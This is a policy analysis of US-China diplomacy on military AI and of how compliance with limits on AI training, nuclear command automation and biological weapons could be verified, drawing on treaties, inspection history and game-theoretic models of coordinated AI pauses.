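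The two governments described the result of the summit differently. War on the Rocks quotes the U.S. government as announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents", super intelligence being the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Chinese government was vaguer, saying that the two countries could continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse, and that AI must stay under human control.

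Neither account, as quoted, defines an incident. A government would have to decide whether to call when its own system malfunctions, when a company in its territory loses control of a model, or only when the other country is in danger. Reporting a failure also exposes a weakness, so each side will be tempted to wait until it is sure, and by then a warning may be useless. The 1967 message was easier to send because it concerned aircraft the Soviets could see for themselves.

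The Americans promised that the "next exchange" would happen by November 2026, a deadline that *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also gave. On November 10, Bessent said in New York that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

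Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month. This does not prove that they broke the promise, because officials may have met quietly or the leaders' conversation may have counted as the exchange.

The American and Chinese armed forces also have a new working group on crisis communication, which first met in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a relay of a South China Morning Post report. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement. The record of such channels is discouraging. China suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call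 from his American counterpart. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the hotline, but made little use of it. Beijing has tended to withhold calls to show displeasure, but a hotline is most useful when relations are at their worst.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

The day after the summit, Bessent told the American channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military AI. The Straits Times quotes three versions of the agreement from the same interview:

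- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version, which covers any military decision, would seem to forbid the automatic mode of the Phalanx gun carried by American warships. In that mode, the gun can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without waiting for a person, although the officer who turned the mode on was arguably "involved".

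The third version would forbid almost nothing that an army does today. It would let thousands of drones choose their own targets once a general had ordered an offensive, because a human would have launched the operation. Nobody has defined a major operation. Involvement is also weaker than control, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation without reading it still counts as involved.

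The Chinese government's own account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military operations. It presents the statement about AI as Xi's view, although it says elsewhere that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

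The two accounts are compatible. Xi may have accepted the American formula in a conversation that his officials chose not to publish, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a specific agreement. A joint text would settle the matter, but neither government seems to have released one. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

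Trump's own remarks clarify little. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders wanted regulations. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published the same day, reports that he rejected global rules. He could want national rules or a bilateral deal while rejecting a global one, but he did not explain the difference.

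Meanwhile, the United States was trying to limit China's capability without asking for its agreement. On November 16, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in foreign data centers. Bessent said the rivalry would not affect the military understanding. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough.

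### The three-power declaration

Later on November 19, Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for the first meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. Their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern UN reform, refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials from the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

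The declaration does not mention AI. Its fourth point could naturally have included the sentence Biden and Xi had accepted two years earlier, which would have committed Russia to the same promise. The leaders may have considered and rejected it, or it may never have come up. The declaration also gives no date, place or officials for the nuclear dialogue, and sets no limit on any weapon.

The peace declaration is still a joint text, unlike the understanding on military AI. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, found that the three governments had published similar versions that differ mainly in the order of the names. Ozimek explains that the promised dialogue might matter because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Washington wants China in any successor, and China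 had resisted such talks for years.

The statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" has a mixed history. Ronald Reagan said it in 1984, and he and Mikhail Gorbachev affirmed it jointly in 1985. Two years later they signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The five long-established nuclear powers repeated the statement in January 2022. Within two months, Russia had invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on higher alert.

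### The Geneva conference

While the leaders met in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva argued over a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any party can block them.

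Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 states wanted such rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. In September, Le Poidevin (2026) had already reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted the talks would succeed.

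*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Løvold reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and describes how the proposal then changed. He works for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticized the outcome, and some of his account rests on what delegates said in corridors.

| Time | Proposed task for the next two years |
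|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

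The Russian delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions to accept any negotiations, and it objected to the word "negotiate" even after the promise of a treaty was dropped from the text. States can still "elaborate" a binding protocol if they all agree. But the mandate does not require them to decide in 2028 whether the rules will be binding, and the same governments will still have a veto.

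Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the agreement a "significant achievement" while conceding that one could see the glass as half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, hopes the next two years will clarify which weapons existing law already allows states to prohibit and which they could only regulate. That would be useful even without a treaty, because governments currently define autonomous weapons differently.

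China's position illustrates the confusion. In 2018 it told the same forum that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off and that kill indiscriminately. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China.

Washington accepted a principle of human involvement from Trump's meeting with Xi but resisted binding rules in Geneva two days later. These positions can be reconciled, since the Geneva rules would apply to individual weapons, the understanding with Xi may apply only to major operations, and the United States has long argued that existing law is enough. But if Washington had meant Bessent's first version, which covered any military decision, it should have found much of the Geneva proposal acceptable. Its opposition suggests that the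 narrowest version is closer to American policy.

### The case for starting with vague pledges

War on the Rocks defends the arrangements in the US–China dialogue as confidence-building measures, which rivals can accept when arms control is out of reach. It says that the arrangements would not slow AI development or change the balance of power, and that they have no means of verification or enforcement. But if the two governments develop shared expectations about how each will behave, a departure from those expectations can serve as an early warning, even if it breaks no law.

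Researchers at Perry World House think nuclear weapons are a promising place to start. They doubt that Cold War arms control can be rebuilt for three nuclear peers, but think international concern about AI could give nuclear diplomacy momentum. They are launching a project to find such measures, so they have a professional interest in the idea, though they acknowledge that commitment problems and domestic politics could make it fail.

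Perry World House disputes the common objection that AI changes too quickly for any agreement to stay relevant. It argues that the speed of AI research matters less than the speed at which armed forces adopt its results. An army has to fit a new tool into training, doctrine and routine, so an agreement made now would govern capabilities that remain unsettled for years. Perry World House adds that commercial AI already has partly public testing methods, which diplomats can refer to without asking anyone to disclose a secret program.

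The absorption argument is strongest for nuclear command, where the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in one of its communications systems until 2019. It is weaker for cyber operations, where the NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement. AI may also reach nuclear advice sooner than the argument implies, because an analyst can start using a chatbot without anyone changing the official system.

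### Why governments put off binding rules

States also have a reason to keep their pledges vague. When a technology is new, a government does not know how useful it will become or who will lead in it, so it cannot tell what it would give up by making a promise. Perry World House lists this wish for flexibility among the obstacles to agreement, citing Justin Key Canfil's *The Opacity Trap: Why States Wait to Govern Emerging Technologies* (2026). On this account, a state may refuse a binding rule on AI even if it does not plan to break the rule.

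The first ban on bombing from the air shows what can happen when governments put off a permanent ban. In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, but only for five years. An American delegate had argued against a permanent ban because future aircraft might be accurate enough to shorten wars. When the conference renewed the ban in 1907, France, Germany and Russia did not join. Aeroplanes were flying by then, and all three countries used them to drop bombs in the First World War.

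Waiting does not always help, though. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed them there. Neither superpower had an orbital force to dismantle or an industry to protect, and ground-based missiles already met the military need. Uncertainty about a technology can make a promise to limit it look risky, but it also means that few people yet depend on the uses the promise would ban. That advantage is disappearing for military AI as armies buy more of it.

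### What a free promise can prove

On a skeptical reading, a rival learns nothing from a pledge that requires no sacrifice. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival, B, will hold back. If B would certainly make the pledge whether it was honest or planning to cheat, A's confidence should stay at 50 percent after hearing it. If an honest B would certainly make the pledge but a cheating B would do so only half the time, A's confidence should rise to about 67 percent.

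In the version of the Stag Hunt where misplaced trust could mean conquest, A needed to be about 89 percent sure that its rival would hold back. If A started from even odds, it would need a pledge that seven out of eight cheats would refuse to make. A statement that humans should be involved in major operations would not make A any surer, because every cheat would be willing to make it.

This is a good argument against relying on the Shenzhen understanding for anything a state would be tempted to do in secret. It applies less well to automated nuclear launch, which a state with a secure second strike has no reason to want. Such a state's pledge is believable because the state gives up so little, but for the same reason the pledge is no evidence of how the state would treat a restriction that hurt its interests.

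A pledge that is easy to make can also help doubters inside a government, like the Soviet officers who saw no use for germ weapons. An officer in Beijing or Washington who opposes automating some part of nuclear command can now quote his own president. This helps more if the promise was written down, so the Lima statement is more useful than the one from Shenzhen.

War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. The clearest case is the Geneva process, where diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade while armies have begun to use increasingly autonomous ones. The US–China dialogue is too new for that criticism. It would deserve more confidence if the two governments published the same text, defined what counts as an incident, and answered each other's calls during a dispute over Taiwan.

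## How restraint in AI could be checked

The Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding give neither the United States nor China a way to check whether the other is complying. A stricter agreement, such as a limit on the size of the AI models that either country may train, would need a way to do this. Some of the evidence would be easy to collect, because training the largest models requires buildings full of specialized chips. But a government that lets a rival's inspectors into those buildings takes a risk even if it is complying.

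### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because an inspector who can spot a violation will usually learn other things too, such as where a base is vulnerable. They think fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state that wants to prove its honesty could let the other side look.

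In their model, monitoring has to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or arm than to keep the agreement. Suppose inspectors need at least a 60 percent chance of detecting cheating to deter it, but the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for a 40 percent chance. Then no inspection system will work, even though both states would be better off with an agreement. If inspections revealed only violations, some agreement would always be possible in this model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

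Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even though, by 1996, it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, which it planned to resume once sanctions ended. The office responsible for hiding the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspectors who searched his palaces for weapons would have learned how his guards protected him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

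Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without this trade-off, but this claim is hard to establish. Part of their evidence that thorough inspections would have satisfied the United States comes from a team that searched Iraq after the invasion, while American forces occupied the country.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships without using inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies would notice it. They could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. British officials worried that inspectors would discover what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard," meaning how little war material Britain had in stock.

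Better inspection methods can ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anywhere and at any time, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on the same terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. American negotiators also devised a sensor for one missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

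### What is visible from outside

Frontier AI is trained on industrial-scale computer clusters. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that such a cluster needs thousands of advanced chips, fast connections between them, cooling, and a lot of electricity. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their power supply, and only a few companies can make the chips, so an outsider can estimate how much computing power a site has.

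It is much harder to find out what the site does with that power. The same chips can run a customer-service chatbot in the morning and analyze intercepted messages in the afternoon. A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that someone can copy without changing the original. Nothing visible from outside a military headquarters shows whether the software inside only summarizes reports or also recommends targets.

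*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that nuclear inspectors had better instruments than those available for checking AI. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked alike from outside, and a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, and experts from either side could repeat the measurement. No comparable instrument can show what an AI model will do. Researchers are learning to interpret the numbers inside models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that other experts would accept as conclusive.

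Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests that governments first agree on which weights, code, training data and logs to share, with protections so that none of them has to hand over everything. But Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse access to military code, so most proposals start with computing power.

### Counting the chips

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt superintelligence development. They think their treaty would be technically sufficient today but concede that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

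The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. That is a severe limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the maximum. To enforce the limit, the coalition would first have to find the chips:

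1. Owners report the AI chips they have.
2. Intelligence agencies and police look for unreported chips by following sales records, electricity use and tips.
3. The coalition tracks new chips from the factories that make them.
4. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep them in a monitored facility.

By a rough calculation, 16 of these chips would need two to five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so someone with only 16 could not train a banned model quickly.

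A complete count of AI chips would establish the most AI training each country could do, whatever it claimed to be doing. It would also show a rival how fast the country could mobilize its computing power in a war and where the bottlenecks are. The United States and China have no such register today. They could probably cover new chips fairly soon, because so few factories make them. But many older chips are already in use around the world, and failing to find more of them would not prove that all had been counted.

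### From a building to a training run

Inspectors at a declared data center could compare the chips in the racks with the declared list and check that nobody had removed any. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. No country gives a rival such access to its data centers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a partial precedent. The US government has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, though they are inspecting plants in their own country.

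Inspectors can visit a site to confirm that the chips are there, but to confirm what the chips have been doing, they would need an account of how the chips' time was used. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours to account for in a 30-day month. If the declared work explains 5 million of them, the owner has to explain the other 2.2 million. The developer would also keep records of each training run, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors could pick short stretches of the run at random, repeat them on a computer that both sides trust, and see whether the results match. If the records were false for 5 percent of the stretches, inspectors who checked 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

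These checks could show what the declared chips did, but they might also expose a company's most valuable methods, the pace of its experiments, and which facilities do military work. Engineers hope to build chips that use cryptography to certify one fact, such as the size of a training run, without revealing anything else. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls filterability. Researchers have tested a way to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody knows whether such methods would work against a hostile government.

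A rival could learn a lot even from narrow certificates. It could combine a year of them with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use to estimate when a laboratory will finish its next model. It could also store all this data and analyze it later with better AI.

Inspectors would have to work quickly, because finding a banned model after someone has trained and copied it would be too late to serve as a warning. A limit on training also becomes less useful over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same amount of computing, and some models can do more by computing for longer when they answer a question.

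### Watching researchers

Because better algorithms could undermine a limit on computing, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances frontier AI. That ban would be much harder to check. They cite a study of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips. The draft treaty lets anyone own twice that without monitoring. Inspectors might still notice later stages of the work, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would need to test them on many more chips.

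Scher lists 28 possible ways of checking or reinforcing such a ban, and those for finding secret projects resemble ordinary spying and police work. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, follow payments for chips and recruit insiders. They already do this without anyone's consent, and arms control treaties from the 1970s onward protected some of it by forbidding parties to interfere with each other's spy satellites. Intelligence can establish that a secret project exists, but a state that publishes the evidence may reveal how its agencies got it.

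A whistleblower can explain what goes on inside a building, as Pasechnik did for the Soviet germ program. Scher suggests secure channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers' families. The US program for reporting securities fraud pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Nothing comparable exists for a Chinese or American engineer who wants to tell an international body about a secret AI project in their own country. An informant may lie or reveal legitimate secrets, and the absence of informants does not prove that a country is complying.

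Inspectors at known laboratories could interview researchers, station auditors, or use an AI that reads the laboratory's code and reports only suspected violations. An AI reviewer might protect trade secrets better than a human would, but both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it. No international system of this kind exists yet, and states may hesitate to use the powers they negotiate. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so.

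Monitoring the people who can advance frontier AI is feasible partly because there are so few of them, perhaps tens of thousands. If AI systems take over the research, a secret project will need fewer people who might reveal it. But inspectors could monitor an AI's work more closely than a person's without raising the same privacy objections.

### How much doubt is acceptable

In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. As Daley explains, both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt a government should tolerate, not scientific calculations. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

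Negotiators on AI would have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, how soon, and with what probability. Opponents could treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement was useless. Daley worries about a vicious circle in which one country restricts access for fear of spying, and its rival, left in doubt, demands even more access. He proposes that experts from both countries test monitoring methods together before negotiations begin. Seismologists did this for two decades before the 1996 test ban treaty, but AI changes too fast to take that long.

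Daley also considers a more modest agreement that would let both countries keep developing AI but require them to announce their largest training runs in advance. This might appeal to governments that mainly fear surprise, but a government that expected a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

### How long a leader can pause alone

Imperfect monitoring may be good enough if a country that discovers a violation still has time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much time it would have. He starts with a leading country that stops improving its AI while a follower six months behind keeps improving its own. The follower takes 12 months to catch up in this model, while Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

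The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, the follower catches up ln(1 + u)/δ months after the leader stops. δ is the share of the remaining gap that learning closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If δ is 13.3 percent and u is 3.9, the follower needs 12 months.

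Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used them as inputs to calculate how much the follower would have to depend on the leader for both to be true. In the full version of the model, learning from the leader provides 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. A follower that did more of its own research would catch up sooner.

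The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering work behind new AI models to surpassing human scientists in every field. Two other assumptions are that the leader would get through this period in 18 months at full speed, and that going this fast would carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from its own AI. The table shows the chance of catastrophe from either country's AI if the countries do safety research while they pause.

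| | First country to finish ends the danger from both | Each country's AI stays dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

A one-sided pause therefore helps a lot only if the winner can make the loser's AI safe, for instance through a defensive intervention. Gan does not explain how the winner would do this.

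The leader could also slow down without stopping. It can keep its lead by devoting as little as 0.85 percent of its computing power to making its AI more capable, but the follower would then catch up just as the leader finished. The timing of a slowdown also matters. Capping the monthly risk from the leader's AI would lower the leader's own risk but raise the total risk from 80 to 97 percent, under the more favorable assumption in the table. The cap would slow the leader near the end, when the follower could catch up with equally dangerous AI and less safety research.

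A leader can gain time by keeping its discoveries from leaking. Halving the rate at which the follower learns lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15.

### When monitoring is worth its price

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but each is tempted to advance in secret. Gan assigns each outcome a value that combines survival, control over the future, and costs.

| Outcome for one country | Value |
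|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| Its rival advances secretly and it does not respond in time | 0.6 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. Suppose monitoring has a probability p of exposing cheating in time. If it does, the honest country restarts its own program, and the cheating country gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. Honesty is worth 2.5, which is at least as much as cheating when p is about 32 percent or more.

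Both countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5. At Gan's assumed price, that buys enough monitoring to expose a secret program after 18 months on average. The chance of exposing it within w months is then 1 − e^(−w/18), which reaches 32 percent at 6.9 months, so the agreement can work only while the response window is at least that long.

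The window starts at 12 months and shrinks, even though neither country's AI advances during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months in that time, so a follower that starts cheating later advances faster.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of pausing after paying for enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
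| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so pausing stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. The longest tolerable delay in detection was constant in the repeated game described earlier, but in Gan's model it gets shorter every month. The date on which cooperation fails depends heavily on the model's other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can work |
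|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The honest country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.8 months, which is longer than the 12 they have at the start. With cheaper monitoring, the model stops applying after month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause, because the leader would then restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. Month 31.8 is therefore not a date on which the agreement fails.

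### Why these dates are not forecasts

Gan writes that no evidence guides the main values in the game, and changing them changes the results a lot. For example, the game assumes that a race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, but in Gan's simulation the chance is 80 percent. With the simulation's risks, the leader would at first rather let a cheater get ahead than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation can then work, but only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the countries gain so little from pausing that cooperation fails almost at once.

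The game also counts being overtaken as a strategic defeat. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that observes the full 36-month pause while the follower cheats still finishes first, because the leader's research is much faster. The date of overtaking therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it to attack.

A 32 percent chance of detection is also low by the standards of arms control. It eliminates the expected gain from cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would escape detection 68 percent of the time. Even on the first day of the pause, a government that insisted on a 90 percent chance of detection would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for.

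Gan's most serious omission is the security risk of transparency. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses, but Coe and Vaynman think the budget for inspectors is usually negligible and the main drawback is what inspectors might learn. If that risk grew in proportion to the monitoring and weighed as heavily as the resources, it would double the burden of monitoring, and cooperation in Gan's example would be impossible from the start. Better ways of hiding secrets from inspectors could therefore help an agreement more than cheaper inspectors would.

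### When an agreement should end

Gan's paper tests a proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause frontier AI from 2035 to 2040. That pause would be far longer than any in Gan's example, so the two countries would need a way to relax or end it before it collapsed.

Finke (2026) surveyed treaties as precedents in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and found that none specifies what must happen for the parties to consider its purpose achieved. Most explain only how a dissatisfied member can leave. A fixed end date for an AI agreement would be easy to verify, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A panel of experts could instead decide when AI had become safe enough. This would fit the agreement's purpose better, but governments might reject the panel's verdict or weigh the risks differently.

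Finke recommends limits that would hold for a fixed period, after which a new organization, set up at the start, would specify the conditions for relaxing them. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months to give members time to stay ahead of an outsider building a frontier data center. The fastest construction of one so far has taken about that long.

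A notice period works only if the departing country keeps complying until it ends. In Gan's main example, a follower that gave notice during the first two years of a pause and resumed work that day could not catch up within four months. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in about two and a half months if the pause had already lasted a year. Inspectors would therefore have to stay until the notice period ended.

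### Human control over nuclear weapons

Counting chips does not help verify a promise that humans will control nuclear weapons, because software that advises a president may need only a few chips. War on the Rocks notes that there would be no simple way to verify the promise even if every nuclear state made it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* likewise warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's weapons.

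The parties would first have to agree on what they were checking. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), governments still do not share definitions of "human control" or "human-in-the-loop". The parties would also have to agree on which equipment counts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates that American nuclear command consists of more than 200 separate systems. The boundaries of nuclear command are also becoming less clear. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's strategy for using AI to link all its forces includes nuclear command.

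The trade-off between transparency and security is most severe in nuclear command and control. Inspectors who learned how a launch order reaches the missiles could also learn how to stop it, which would weaken the second-strike capability that makes it safe for a state to wait before launching.

A state could demonstrate its launch procedures without opening the whole system to inspection. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes regular American tests, including simulated electronic launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year. Foreign observers could watch a similar exercise and see that people had to act before the simulated launch could proceed. They would learn that the system can work with humans in charge, but not that it has no other way to launch. Soviet leaders were supposed to switch Perimeter on only in a crisis, so a peacetime visitor could have seen an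 entirely human procedure. The United States keeps detailed results of its tests secret because they would show an enemy how often launch orders might fail to get through.

One-way data links would provide firmer evidence about one part of the system. An optical fiber with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other can carry data in just one direction. A state could use such a link to send warning data to an AI system, which could not send commands back along it. Inspectors could check the hardware without reading any software. But they would have to see the whole network to rule out another route for commands, and no nuclear state is likely to allow that. The link also would not stop an officer from reading the AI's recommendation on a screen and carrying it out by hand.

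Sharing procedures would reveal less about the equipment. In Arms Control Today, Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. He also wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check how they manage the risks. These ideas are at an early stage. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project that is meant to produce a list of specific options. If nuclear states exchanged reports for years, each could check the others' reports against its own intelligence, but it would still have to take most of what it read on trust.

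Even with full access to the software, inspectors could not be certain that a country was restraining its AI. They could record the software's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and later check that the installed copy matched, but this would not prove what the computer ran after they left. They also could not test every situation the software might face, and the results of Jensen and colleagues suggest that a language model that passed a test once might answer differently the next time.

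Automation bias also makes restraint harder to check, because no inspector can know in advance whether an officer who overrules the software in every exercise would do so in a real crisis.

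## How restraint in biological weapons could be checked

Inspectors looking for a secret AI project could at least search for buildings full of specialized chips, but a biological weapons program needs no equally distinctive buildings. A fermenter, the tank in which microbes multiply, works the same way whether it makes vaccine or anthrax, and breweries and food companies own fermenters too.

The stocks can also be very small. A bacterium that divides every half hour could in principle have a trillion descendants within 20 hours, so a state can keep a frozen vial instead of a stockpile. If inspectors announce a visit, staff can destroy the culture before the inspectors arrive and regrow it from the vial after they leave. Plutonium takes far longer to make, and a state can't get rid of it overnight.

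Honest companies also have reasons to keep inspectors out. A drug company may have spent years developing a microbe that makes more of an antibiotic than its competitors' strains. An inspector's swab could pick up living cells, and anyone who grew them would have the strain.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans agents according to their purpose, so even inspectors who saw everything might not be able to tell whether a state had violated it. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) identifies the difficulty of proving malicious intent as the treaty's critical weakness, but supports keeping the purpose-based definition because that definition also covers future technology. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible.

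### What visitors learned in the 1990s

Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, told Britain and the United States where to look. In January 1991 a joint team visited four institutes of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organization behind much of the Soviet biological weapons program. Their hosts said the work was defensive. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the visitors saw a test chamber built to withstand explosions, which vaccine research does not need. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, an employee mentioned work on smallpox, although the only Soviet laboratory with international approval to keep the virus was in Moscow. The team left convinced that the Soviet Union had a weapons program, but the Soviet government still denied it.

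A Soviet team toured four American sites that December. Ken Alibek, a member of the team, later wrote that the disused buildings he saw convinced him the Americans had stopped making germ weapons. His superiors wanted the team's report to say the opposite.

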